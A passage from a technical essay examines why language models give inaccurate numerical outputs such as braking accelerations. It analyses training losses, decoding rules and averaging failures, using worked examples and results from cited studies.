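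The example supports premise 3 most strongly. The model wrote a wrong time to collision and then answered with hard braking, as one would expect if it relied on its own calculation. The order alone doesn't prove that the error caused the braking, because the model might have answered −5 whatever it had written. A researcher could test this by correcting the time to collision in the reasoning text, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether the braking disappears, but the study didn't do so.

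A direct predictor writes no reasoning in which it could miscalculate a time to collision, so premise 4 is true to that extent. But the plain neural networks in the study were direct predictors trained on real accelerations with squared error, and they had more collisions than any other kind of model. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same weakness in data-driven models of pedestrians, which may predict physically impossible paths, especially over long periods.

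The models without collisions had some other source of good behaviour, either a formula with braking built in or a wide range of situations labelled by a language model. Some researchers add constraints to direct predictors for this reason. *RACER* describes a network that predicts how adaptive cruise control behaves, with limits on how acceleration may respond that are much like those in KIDL. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) instead uses language models to find a formula, which then calculates the accelerations.

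The −5 case illustrates the explanation but does not establish it. Wang and colleagues chose the case because it went wrong, so it can't show how often such errors occur. Even if they had picked it at random, one bad answer in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. They could have made a much better estimate from the 50,000 responses, for example by counting how often one of the five answers was far from the rest, but they report no such count.

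### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a model released in 2026. DeepSeek V2.5 is now at least two model generations behind, and today's best models are much less likely to make a mistake when dividing one small number by another. The closest later test uses two reasoning models from 2025, and their failures are harder to blame on arithmetic.

In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each control two simulated cars approaching a merge point where neither car had the right of way. A separate copy of the model drove each car. Once a second, the model received the speeds and distances and returned a plan of 20 accelerations for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out only the first second of each plan. The researchers compared 110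 trials per model with recordings of people who had done the same task in a driving simulator.

A model's average gap can match the human average even when some of its individual decisions are dangerous. Cars controlled by Gemini left an average gap of 3.84 m at the merge, almost the same as the 3.85 m left by people, but they collided in 25.45% of trials, compared with 2.83% for people. Cars controlled by o3 never collided, but they left an average gap of 9.28 m.

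No car could brake at 5 m/s² in this experiment, because the models had to answer with values between −1 and 1, which the simulator converted to accelerations of at most 2.5 m/s² in either direction. Every acceleration was physically possible, but Gemini's cars still crashed in a quarter of the trials. Limiting the output rules out the most extreme numbers, but a model can still choose an acceleration that is wrong for the situation.

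Gemini and o3 also responded differently from people to relative speed, the central quantity in the −5 case. When the expected lead at the merge point was the same, people who started faster than the other driver were less likely to merge first. Gemini showed the opposite tendency, and o3 showed no clear response. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that a text description of the traffic may not be enough for this kind of reasoning, but that biases in the training data could also be responsible.

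Small prompt changes had large and inconsistent effects. When the researchers stopped showing the models their previous plan, o3 began to respond to relative speed as people do, and Gemini's collision rate fell to 16.36%. When they stopped asking for an explicit decision to merge first or yield, o3 improved in the same way, but Gemini's collision rate rose to 38.18%. If the generative objective were the main cause of bad driving, it would be hard to explain why two language models with broadly similar training differ so much, or why a prompt's effect depends on the model. The experiment did not include a direct predictor, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

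Other language models have erred towards caution. The agents in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* chose driving actions instead of writing accelerations, and often avoided collisions by slowing down or doing nothing. On a fast highway, Google's Gemma3-12B had a speed score of only 0.05. The researchers attribute part of its apparent success to the simulator, in which driving very slowly is an easy way to avoid collisions.

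The most recent of these experiments allows the quality of the reasoning to be judged separately from the quality of the numbers. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had 22 copies of GLM-4-Flash, a small Chinese model, drive around a 230 m ring road. Every half second, each copy wrote down its reasoning and chose a change of speed, while separate software prevented collisions. The reasoning consistently covered speed, gap and relative speed, but the chosen changes varied from car to car, and stop-and-go waves formed.

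Random sampling explains little of this variation, since a sixfold change in the temperature setting altered it by only about 8%. The waves are physically plausible, since human drivers produced them on a track of the same size in a 2008 experiment. But the result complicates the idea that bad numbers come from bad reasoning, because here sensible reasoning came with numbers that did not work well together.

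## Whether next-token training makes numbers inaccurate

The explanation's first premise, that next-token training does not reward closeness to the true value, is correct for a single training example. Suppose the correct digit is 2, and two models each give it a probability of 0.5. The first model splits the other 0.5 evenly between 1 and 3, while the second puts all of it on 9. Both have a log loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693. But if each model samples its answer from these probabilities, the expected squared error is 0.25 × 1² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.5 for the first and 0.5 × 7² = 24.5 for the second.

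Several research groups see next-token training as a basic reason for unreliable numbers. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* that log loss does not reward a model for favouring values close to the correct one.

### What log loss rewards over many examples

Training uses many examples, and this changes the argument. Let p(y) be the frequency with which each value *y* really follows a given context, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Over a long run of examples, the average log loss is

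−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly, so the expected loss is lowest only then. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper.

Suppose the digit in the example is really 2 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 3 a quarter of the time. The near-miss model then has the lowest possible average loss, 1.04. The far-miss model assigns no probability to 1 or 3, so its average loss is infinite. Moving 0.01 to each of them and leaving 0.48 on 9 would only reduce its average loss to 2.65. If the digit is always 2, both models can lower their loss by moving probability to 2, and both end with the right answer.

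The true distribution determines the best estimate under any usual measure of error. For example, its mean minimizes expected squared error, and its median minimizes expected absolute error. A loss that ignores the distance between numbers can therefore still lead to accurate predictions. But the model has to learn from the data that 2 is next to 3, whereas squared error accounts for distance from the start.

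### How many examples the digits need

Song and Bahri prove a theorem about how the amount of data affects what a model can learn this way. They scale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and write each one as *k* binary digits, which divide the range into 2ᵏ equal bins. A model that learns these digits with log loss is in effect learning a histogram. With *N* training examples, its risk is

R ≈ (2⁻²ᵏ / 12) ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2ᵏ / N

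Here *f* is the true probability density and *f*′ is its slope. The risk is the squared difference between the true and estimated densities, added up over the whole range and averaged over possible training sets.

The first term is the bias, which arises because a histogram is flat within each bin while the true density slopes. Each extra digit divides the bias by four. The second term is the variance, which arises because each bin contains only a few examples. Each extra digit doubles the variance, so adding digits makes the histogram less coarse but noisier.

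Song and Bahri tested the theorem on a bell-shaped distribution with 16,384 examples. For this case, the formula gives a risk of about 0.004 with four digits, 0.003 with five, 0.004 with six and 0.06 with ten. About five digits also worked best in the experiment.

With only 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the network did much better than the formula predicts, while a model with a separate score for every bin followed the formula closely. Song and Bahri suggest that the digit-writing network tends to learn smooth distributions and so does not fit the noise in bins with few examples. If they are right, this tendency partly makes up for the fact that log loss ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one.

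The theorem assumes that the network can represent any distribution and that training finds the best fit. It is also about a single distribution, as if all *N* examples came from the same state. In recorded traffic almost every state is slightly different, so a car-following model has to generalise from similar states, which the theorem does not address.

### Writing digits against computing a value

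Song and Bahri's comparison of output heads is close to the fair test that the car-following study lacked, because all their networks process the inputs in the same way. On artificial functions with five inputs and about 100,000 training examples, the digit-writing head scored 89.56 and an ordinary squared-error head scored 89.08 on a measure of how well predictions rank the outcomes. With 20 inputs, the digit-writing head scored 86.11 and the squared-error head 86.78. On real datasets with up to 10,000 examples, the digit-writing head did better on most tasks.

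With about ten examples, the ordinary head also sometimes did worse than the digit-writing head, even though digits should be hardest to learn from so little data. Its outputs were numerically unstable.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 100 datasets in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*. A network with an ordinary head had an average root mean square error of 0.5563. A digit-writing network trained only with log loss had an average error of 0.5327 when each prediction was the mean of 128 samples. So next-token training does not by itself make numbers inaccurate.

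But these networks are very different from a chat model. In Song and Bahri's main experiments, the digit-writing head had one layer of 32 units. It used one token per digit, and the software blocked any token that would not form a valid number. The head wrote no reasoning text and was not trained with reinforcement learning. Song and Bahri expect the multi-digit tokens and looser sampling of modern language models to reduce accuracy, but they did not test this.

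### The digits that matter most

Log loss gives every token equal weight, but some tokens affect the value far more than others. If the correct acceleration is −5.0 m/s², a wrong last digit changes it by at most 0.9 m/s². A wrong first digit can change it by up to 5 m/s², and a missing minus sign changes it by 10 m/s². In scientific notation, a wrong exponent multiplies or divides the number by ten or more.

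Suppose the true value is always 1, and a model writes 1 with probability 0.9999 and 1,000,000 otherwise. Its log loss is 0.0001, close to the minimum of 0, but its expected squared error is about 100 million and the mean of its distribution is about 101. A model can therefore have nearly the lowest possible log loss and still have a very large squared error. Strict properness guarantees the right distribution only at the minimum.

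Limiting the range reduces this problem. If all values lie within a range of width *W*, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that

|model's mean − true mean| ≤ W √(D/2)

where *D* is the amount by which the model's average log loss exceeds the minimum. For accelerations between −8 and 4 m/s², *W* is 12, so an excess of 0.0002 allows an error in the mean of at most 0.12 m/s². Without a limit on the range, there is no such guarantee.

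Song and Bahri found that a network writing numbers as a sign, an exponent and digits had a tiny chance of producing a huge number even when all the real values were moderate. Averaging more samples could then increase the error, because a larger set was more likely to include an outlier. They reduced the error by training the network to write each number several times in a row and taking a majority vote on each digit.

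Chen and colleagues found a more serious failure when they took a model that predicts how long programs run on a graphics processor and trained it further on one dataset with log loss. Its root mean square error rose from 1.095 to 16.37, although its rank correlation with the true times improved slightly, from 0.536 to 0.555. A few enormous predictions would explain both changes, since they greatly increase squared error but barely affect a ranking.

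If so, the rare unlucky samples that Song and Bahri describe were not the cause, because each prediction was the median of 64 samples. It could be enormous only if at least half the samples for that program were enormous. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training damaged abilities the model had learned earlier.

### Text about the world and measurements of a system

Log loss is strictly proper, so its expected value is lowest only when a model predicts the distribution its training data came from. For a network trained on measurements, this is the distribution of the measured quantity, but for a general language model it is the distribution of what people write. If a passage describes a car 20 m behind another and stops just before giving the acceleration, the best prediction is the distribution of numbers that writers would put there. Writers may mention emergency stops more often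 than slight adjustments, even though drivers make slight adjustments far more often.

Numbers on the web are especially likely to start with small digits. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced a bias in the first digits of language models' numbers to web text.

Training on the same passages with squared error would not solve this problem, because the network would learn the average of the numbers that people write, which may not match how drivers behave.

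*Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) shows what log loss can achieve when the training data come from the system being predicted. In this Google project, a model read a text description of the state of one of Google's computing clusters and wrote the cluster's predicted efficiency as digits. The model had 60 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and was not trained on any general text. Its training examples came from a simulator that recreates the state of real clusters and takes 1 to 18 hours to produce one result. Each task covered one cluster for one month and had between 28,000 and 56,000 examples.

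The predictions' rank correlation with the outcomes averaged 0.9 and reached 0.99 in the best case. Their mean squared error was one hundredth that of regression methods that used tables of features. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the text contained details that the tables left out. No model's expected squared error can be lower than the variance in the outcome that remains once its inputs are known, so leaving out relevant details raises the minimum error.

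Akhauri and colleagues preferred log loss because, with squared error, the tasks with the widest range of values would have dominated training. Their results suggest that when a general chat model gives an inaccurate acceleration, the cause is more likely a lack of measurements than the choice of loss.

### Adding distance to the loss

If ignoring distance were the main cause of numerical errors, a loss that includes distance should greatly reduce them. Researchers have tried several.

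Number token loss adds a penalty at each digit:

Σᵥ p̂(v) |v − d|

Here *d* is the correct digit and p̂(v) is the model's probability for digit *v*, counting only the ten digits. Training combines this penalty with ordinary log loss.

Zuo and colleagues use distribution matching, which compares all the digit probabilities with the correct answer at once. Let r(v) be p̂(v) for each wrong digit and p̂(v) − 1 for the correct one. The main term is

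Σᵤ Σᵥ K(u, v) r(u) r(v), with K(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ²)

*K* is close to 1 for neighbouring digits, so probability on a neighbour largely offsets the probability missing from the correct digit. Another term discourages sharp differences in *r* between neighbours.

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) works with the complete number. As Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, describe it, the loss is

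(y − E[ŷ])²

where *y* is the true value and E[ŷ] is the mean of all the numbers the model might write. In practice, developers have to estimate this mean from samples or a list of candidate values.

The following table applies each penalty to the two models from the start of the section. The correct digit is 2.

| Penalty | Near-miss model (0.25 each on 1 and 3) | Far-miss model (0.5 on 9) |
|---|---|---|
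| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected squared error | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| Number token loss, added penalty | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Distribution matching, main term with σ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| RAFT | 0 | 12.25 |

RAFT gives the near-miss model a penalty of zero because its mean is exactly 2. A model that split its answers evenly between 0 and 4 would also have a penalty of zero, so RAFT rewards an accurate mean but not a narrow distribution.

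The gains from distance-based losses vary widely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, distribution matching raised a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 54.99% to 57.77%. The gains were much larger for reading the time from pictures of clocks, where Ministral-3's accuracy rose from 82.36% to 97.56% and its average error fell from 37 minutes to 8. Accuracy on questions about charts changed by less than two percentage points.

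Zuo and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from the distances themselves. They shuffled the digits in the main term, so that it treated unrelated digits as neighbours. On the clock task, a Qwen2.5 model that reads images scored 46.39% with log loss alone, 67.98% with shuffled distances and 68.61% with true distances. On the other four tasks, shuffled distances kept about 28% to 87% of the gain. True distances were always best, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that numerical closeness is what matters. But shuffled distances produced nearly all the improvement on clocks. Any added penalty on numbers makes them count for more in training, which may explain much of the gain.

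Zheng and colleagues found that number token loss raised five language models' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. But Zuo and colleagues found that it lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.72% to 48.12%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that number token loss makes models too certain of their digits. They propose digit entropy loss, which has no distance term. Its added penalty is

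Σᵥ w p̂(v) B(v)

where B(v) is the log loss on the yes-or-no question of whether *v* is the correct digit. The weight *w* depends on the digit's place and is 1 for units, 3 for tens and 5 for hundreds. This gives some extra importance to leading digits, though far less than the tenfold difference in value between places.

Digit entropy loss raised the five models' average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also measured the size of the errors in one model's GSM8K answers on a logarithmic scale. It was 0.72 with log loss, 0.63 with digit entropy loss and 0.78 with number token loss. In a separate test without the place weights, adding a distance term to digit entropy loss lowered average accuracy from 55.1% to 54.3%. The best loss in this comparison therefore ignores numerical distance, as log loss does, which is hard to explain if ignoring distance is the main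 fault of log loss.

### Training on the whole number

A possible reason for the weak effect of distance is that these penalties apply to one digit at a time. If the correct number is 20, the number token penalty is the same for a model that starts to write 19 as for one that starts to write 30, since 1 and 3 are equally far from 2, even though 19 is off by 1 and 30 is off by 10.

Chen and colleagues avoid this with reinforcement learning. Their model writes a complete number *ŷ*, a program converts it to a value, and the reward is −(ŷ − y)². If the target is 100, an answer of 101 gets a much higher reward than 200, although each has only one wrong digit. Applied to the networks already trained with log loss, this method reduced the average error on the 100 datasets from 0.5327 to 0.5151. Two versions of number token loss reached only 0.5307 and 0.5320.

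Reinforcement learning also avoided the huge errors on the dataset of program running times. It left the root mean square error at 1.094, while further training with the distance-based losses raised it to between 24 and 560. But an error of 1.094 is no better than the error from predicting the average time for every program.

With the squared-error reward, a model gets the highest expected reward by writing the mean every time, so training pushes it towards a single answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the entropy of the output distribution fell by more than half, and they warn that this harms calibration. Reinforcement learning with this reward makes a language model more like a direct predictor, which gives no information about uncertainty.

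Another option is to predict the number without writing digits. RELISH, a method by Su and Lease, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate regression head with about 3.5 million parameters. The head starts with a learned vector and updates it three times using the model's internal representations of every token in the prompt. A linear formula then converts the vector to a number. The training loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

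Su and Lease compared these methods on six datasets, using four language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models scored the similarity of two sentences, the quality of a translation or the quality of statistical code. Errors are root mean square errors as a percentage of the score range.

| Method | Error (%) | Correlation with true scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, model writes the score | 25.1 | 55.0 |
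| Simple linear head on the unchanged model | 23.1 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning with log loss, model writes the score | 18.9 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuning with log loss, prediction is the mean of the model's distribution | 17.9 | 61.8 |
| RAFT | 15.7 | 66.1 |
| RELISH | 12.6 | 72.9 |

The comparison most relevant to the premise is between RAFT and log loss with the same kind of prediction, where changing the training loss reduced the error from 17.9% to 15.7%. But a predictive objective was not enough to make a model accurate. The simple linear head used the same loss as RELISH but had almost twice the error, and it also did worse than models trained with log loss to write the score. Su and Lease conclude from further tests that RELISH's advantage comes mainly from how it gathers information, not from its loss. RAFT did better than RELISH when there were fewer than 256 training examples.

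None of these tasks involves a physical quantity, so the gains could be larger or smaller for accelerations or temperatures.

### Errors that follow from missing knowledge

The argument from strict properness assumes enough data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows why errors arise when data are limited, even if every training text is true.

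They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test by labelling a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

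err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv is the share of texts the model mislabels in the "is it valid?" test, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and their true probability.

The proof covers the two ways of labelling a text wrongly. The first is to label an error as valid because the model generates it with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. This adds 1/(2|E|) to the labelling error rate and at least twice as much to the generation error rate. The second is to label a valid text as an error because its probability is below the threshold. If δ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because each has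 a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must belong to errors.

Log loss keeps δ small because, if δ were not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. A model trained this way has to spread probability over alternatives it cannot rule out. It could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then not match the training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that errors are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

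Suppose a model has to choose one of 120 accelerations, from −8.0 to 3.9 m/s² in steps of 0.1, and only one is correct. With no information, it gives each a probability of 1/120. This is below the threshold of 1/119, so the model labels every value as an error and misclassifies the correct answers, which make up half the test. The lower bound on its error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 1/119, or about 99.2%. Its actual error rate is 119/120, which is also about 99.2%.

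Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler result for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The density of an obscure alloy, published in one data sheet, is a similar fact. A model that has not learned it can still write a plausible but wrong density. The acceleration of a car following another is not arbitrary in this sense, because it depends on the cars' speeds and the gap between them in a regular way that a model can learn.

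The bound applies most directly to models straight after pretraining. Later training can change the probabilities and increase δ, which weakens the bound.

### Why impossible numbers are different

The bound is much less informative about impossible numbers. Kalai and colleagues' basic theorem covers only plausible texts. They also give a version that counts nonsense as an error, but the "is it valid?" test still contains no nonsense. If a temperature of −200 K counts as nonsense, the bound gives no reason to expect a model to write it.

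Even if −200 K counts as plausible because it looks like an ordinary temperature, the simple rule that no absolute temperature is below zero separates the impossible temperatures from the rest. A model that had learned this rule would make almost no mistakes in the test, so the lower bound would be close to zero. The model might still write an impossible temperature, but the theorem would not explain why.

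The same is true of the −5 m/s² in Wang and colleagues' example. Suppose the model gave +1 a probability of 0.8 and −5 a probability of 0.2, in line with its five answers, and only +1 was correct out of the same 120 values. The model would wrongly label one value, −5, as valid. The bound would be 2 × 1/238 − 1/119, which is zero, even though the model would be wrong 20% of the time. Missing knowledge is also a poor explanation for the error, because the model usually gives the right answer.

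However, a rule that is easy for people may be hard for a language model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letters in a word, which is hard for a model that reads tokens instead of letters. They also discuss old language models that chose each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. Similarly, if a model cannot relate braking to the gap and the closing speed, it will fail to recognise many accelerations that do not fit the state, and the bound will again imply errors.

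To distinguish these cases, researchers could collect the impossible numbers that a model generates and ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether each number is possible. If the answers are usually no, the model can recognise its errors, and the cause is more likely to be decoding or the reasoning text than what the model learned from its training data.

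## Choosing one number from the model's distribution

A model with a good distribution over numbers can still give a bad answer, because decoding has to turn the distribution into one number. The explanation's second premise is that decoding returns the most likely text, which may not contain the best estimate.

The most likely response does not always contain the most likely number, which is why Wang and colleagues' two formulas can disagree. Suppose a model has five possible responses. One contains −5 m/s² and has a probability of 0.30, while the other four contain +1 m/s² and have a probability of 0.175 each. The most likely response contains −5, but the most likely number is +1, with a total probability of 0.70.

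Each additional token multiplies the probability of a response by at most 1, so the most likely response tends to be short. A short, careless line of reasoning can therefore be more probable than each of several longer, correct ones.

Finding the most likely response exactly is infeasible, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). Greedy decoding only approximates it, and could return either number in this example. If the four correct responses all begin with "The" and the other one begins with "Closing", greedy decoding picks "The", which has a probability of 0.70, and ends at +1. If all five begin with different words, it picks "Closing", which has a probability of 0.30, and ends at −5. The acceleration therefore depends on wording that has nothing to do with the traffic.

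A single random response would be −5 30% of the time, and a majority vote over several responses makes that result less likely. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues found that majority voting gave better results than greedy decoding on all four language models they tested.

### The best number depends on the penalty

Summing over the reasoning gives a distribution over numbers, but the best number to report depends on how the user scores errors. If only an exact match counts, that number is the mode, the most probable value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) sets out the theory for other penalties, where the median is best for absolute error and the mean for squared error.

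The result for squared error follows from one equation. For a true value *y* and a reported number *r*,

E[(y − r)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − r)²

Only the last term depends on *r*, and it is zero when *r* is the mean. With absolute error, raising *r* slightly brings it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it. The best *r* therefore has half the probability on each side.

Wang and colleagues' five samples were −5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the true value is −5 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, the expected penalties are as follows.

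| Reported number | Chance of missing the exact value | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode and median) | 20% | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| −0.2 (mean) | 100% | 1.92 | 5.76 |
| −5 | 80% | 4.8 | 28.8 |

The mean has the lowest expected squared error, although none of the five answers was close to it. The simplest student network in that study would learn roughly this mean from those answers.

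Percentage error, which businesses often use, favours low numbers. Suppose a car's stopping distance is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60 m. The mean and the median are both 40 m, but reporting 20 m gives the lowest expected percentage error, 39% compared with 44% for 40 m. A driver who relied on 20 m would stop too late two times out of three.

Errors in one direction can also do more harm than errors in the other. Suppose that, for each m/s² of error, braking too little does more than four times as much harm as braking too much. The best report for the five samples is then −5. But this treats the model's 20% as a real 20% chance that hard braking is necessary, even though the −5 came from a miscalculated time to collision. The spread of a model's samples shows how much its answers vary, which may have little to do with what could happen on the road.

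### Regression-aware inference

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, turned these rules into a procedure called RAIL:

1. Sample *K* answers at temperature *T*, and record each answer *ŷᵢ* with its probability *p̂ᵢ*.
2. Choose an effective temperature *T*′ and give each answer the weight wᵢ = p̂ᵢ^α, where α = T/T′ − 1.
3. For squared error, report the weighted mean Σ wᵢŷᵢ / Σ wᵢ. For absolute error, report the weighted median.

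If *T*′ equals *T*, all samples count equally. A lower *T*′ gives more weight to probable answers. With *T* = 1 and *T*′ = ¼, α is 3. If +1 has a probability of 0.8 and −5 has a probability of 0.2, their weights are 0.8³ = 0.512 and 0.2³ = 0.008. The mean of five samples, four of +1 and one of −5, then rises from −0.2 to 0.98. Strong weighting therefore brings the mean close to the mode.

The three rules can give three different numbers. In an example from the paper, a model reads a product review and gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The mode is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2.

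Lukasik and colleagues tested RAIL on three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023. The models scored the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, or predicted a review's star rating. Each test had 1,500 examples, and RAIL used 16 samples with an effective temperature of ¼.

| Task | Model size | Error, greedy decoding | Error, RAIL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (root mean square error) | Smallest | 1.078 | 1.028 | 4.6% |
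| | Middle | 0.685 | 0.649 | 5.3% |
| | Largest | 0.628 | 0.610 | 2.9% |
| Star rating (mean absolute error) | Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 | 4.2% |
| | Middle | 0.301 | 0.285 | 5.3% |
| | Largest | 0.294 | 0.291 | 1.0% |

On sentence similarity, two samples were enough to do better than greedy decoding, and more than eight added little.

The largest model gained least. Lukasik and colleagues connect this with the entropy of the samples, which measures how widely they spread. On star ratings, entropy fell from 1.064 in the smallest model to 0.361 in the largest. When nearly all samples agree, the mean, median and mode are almost the same.

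On sentence similarity, however, the entropy fell only from 1.141 to 0.976, and the shrinking gain seems to come from the weighting. With an unweighted mean at temperature 1, the error fell by 6.6% for the smallest model and by 7.6% for the largest, so the gain does not always shrink as models get larger.

The paper's second baseline is the most probable of the 16 samples. It did far worse than greedy decoding, with an error of 0.826 on star ratings for the smallest model. This is odd because a rating is a single digit, so the most probable sample should nearly always match the greedy answer. Greedy decoding is therefore the safer comparison.

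The experiment used prompts for a number without reasoning text, so it tests the choice between mean, median and mode but not the benefit of combining different lines of reasoning. It also included no physical quantities. RAFT, described earlier, applies the same idea during training.

### Reading the distribution without sampling

Sampling many answers is slow. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked whether a model's activations, the values its layers compute while processing the prompt, already contain its distribution. If so, a small separate network called a probe could read the mean or median from the activations before the model writes any digits.

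The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta that writes one digit per token. Each prompt was a series of numbers for the model to continue. The researchers sampled 100 continuations of each series and calculated their mean and median. They then trained probes to predict the mean, the median and the greedy answer from the activations of the last eight layers at the end of the prompt. One part of each probe predicts the number's order of magnitude and another predicts its value at that scale, because the largest numbers would otherwise dominate training.

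The probes identified the correct order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probes' mean squared error was 0.006 in predicting the model's mean and median and 0.015 in predicting its greedy answer. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about digits the model has not yet written.

Piskorz and colleagues also compared the predictions with the true next values, which is a direct test of the second premise.

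| Prediction | Mean squared error, from the model's own output | Mean squared error, from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.0668 | 0.0652 |
| Mean | 0.0555 | 0.0562 |
| Median | 0.0553 | 0.0561 |

The mean of the samples had about 17% lower squared error than the greedy answer, so the premise that greedy decoding does not give the best estimate is correct. The probe for the mean was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples. But this improvement and those from RAIL are far too small to explain accelerations that are wrong by 6 m/s², unless such errors are rare.

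Other probes predicted intervals. On artificial series, the intervals meant to contain 90% of the model's samples contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of them. On real data, such as passenger numbers and births, they contained 88.5% when the probe's training data included the same datasets, 82.1% on datasets the probe had not seen, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

These percentages describe how well the probe predicts the model's answers, so an interval could contain 90% of the samples and still miss the true value if the model is consistently wrong. The method also needs a new probe for every model and access to the model's activations, which companies that sell their models as an online service do not usually give. Training a probe takes many samples, so the method saves time only if people then use the probe often. The model wrote no reasoning text in these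 tests, and a probe that reads only the prompt might do worse if later reasoning changes the answer.

### When the mean steers into an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, and a car should pass 1.5 m to its left or 1.5 m to its right with equal probability. The mean of −1.5 and +1.5 is 0, which steers the car into the obstacle. The mean falls in a gap in F(*S*), the set of values that the situation allows. Minimizing squared error can therefore produce a physically implausible value even when every training example is safe.

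The median is no more reliable here, because every number from −1.5 to +1.5 m is a median when the two sides are equally likely. If 51% of the probability is on the left, the median and the mode are both on the left, but the mean moves only to −0.03 m. In both cases, the mode is on one side or the other.

Researchers in driving and robotics have known about this problem for years. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes it in overtaking and presents a network trained to predict several bell-shaped distributions instead of one value. The car follows the centre of the distribution with the most weight. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026), Peng, Zhang and colleagues first calculate the open passages between obstacles, and their walking robot then chooses one.

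*ZipDrift* (Zhang, 2026) measured how often averaging causes crashes. In a simulation, a small race car approached a slower one. The faster car's controller planned only 0.15 seconds ahead, so it needed a correction to start moving sideways in time. The correction was a single number, positive for one side and negative for the other. In 53% of 800 situations, there were safe corrections to both sides. The table gives crash rates for 200 test situations.

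| Source of the correction | Crashes, both sides safe | Crashes, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.1% | 2.0% |
| Network trained towards the mean of good corrections | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Network trained to copy an expert that always picks its better side | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| One random sample from a generative model | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Best of eight samples, as judged by another network | 0.3% | 0.0% |

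When only one group of corrections was good, the mean caused no crashes and did better than a single random sample. It failed only when there were good corrections on both sides.

The regression network rarely crashed in these situations when it copied a consistent expert, but its crash rate when both sides were safe rose to 31.6% if the expert broke near-ties at random. The danger therefore comes from training with squared error on examples that mix different choices. Small differences between experts could easily produce such a mixture, because in about half the situations where the expert had two solutions, their costs differed by less than 0.5%.

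Accelerations can have the same problem. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 40 m from a traffic light that will stay yellow for three seconds. If it keeps its speed, it crosses the line after 2.7 seconds. If it brakes at 2.8 m/s², it stops at the line. If it brakes at the mean of these two accelerations, 1.4 m/s², it crosses after 3.1 seconds, when the light is red. In ordinary car following, however, the sensible accelerations usually form one continuous range, so their mean is also in that range.

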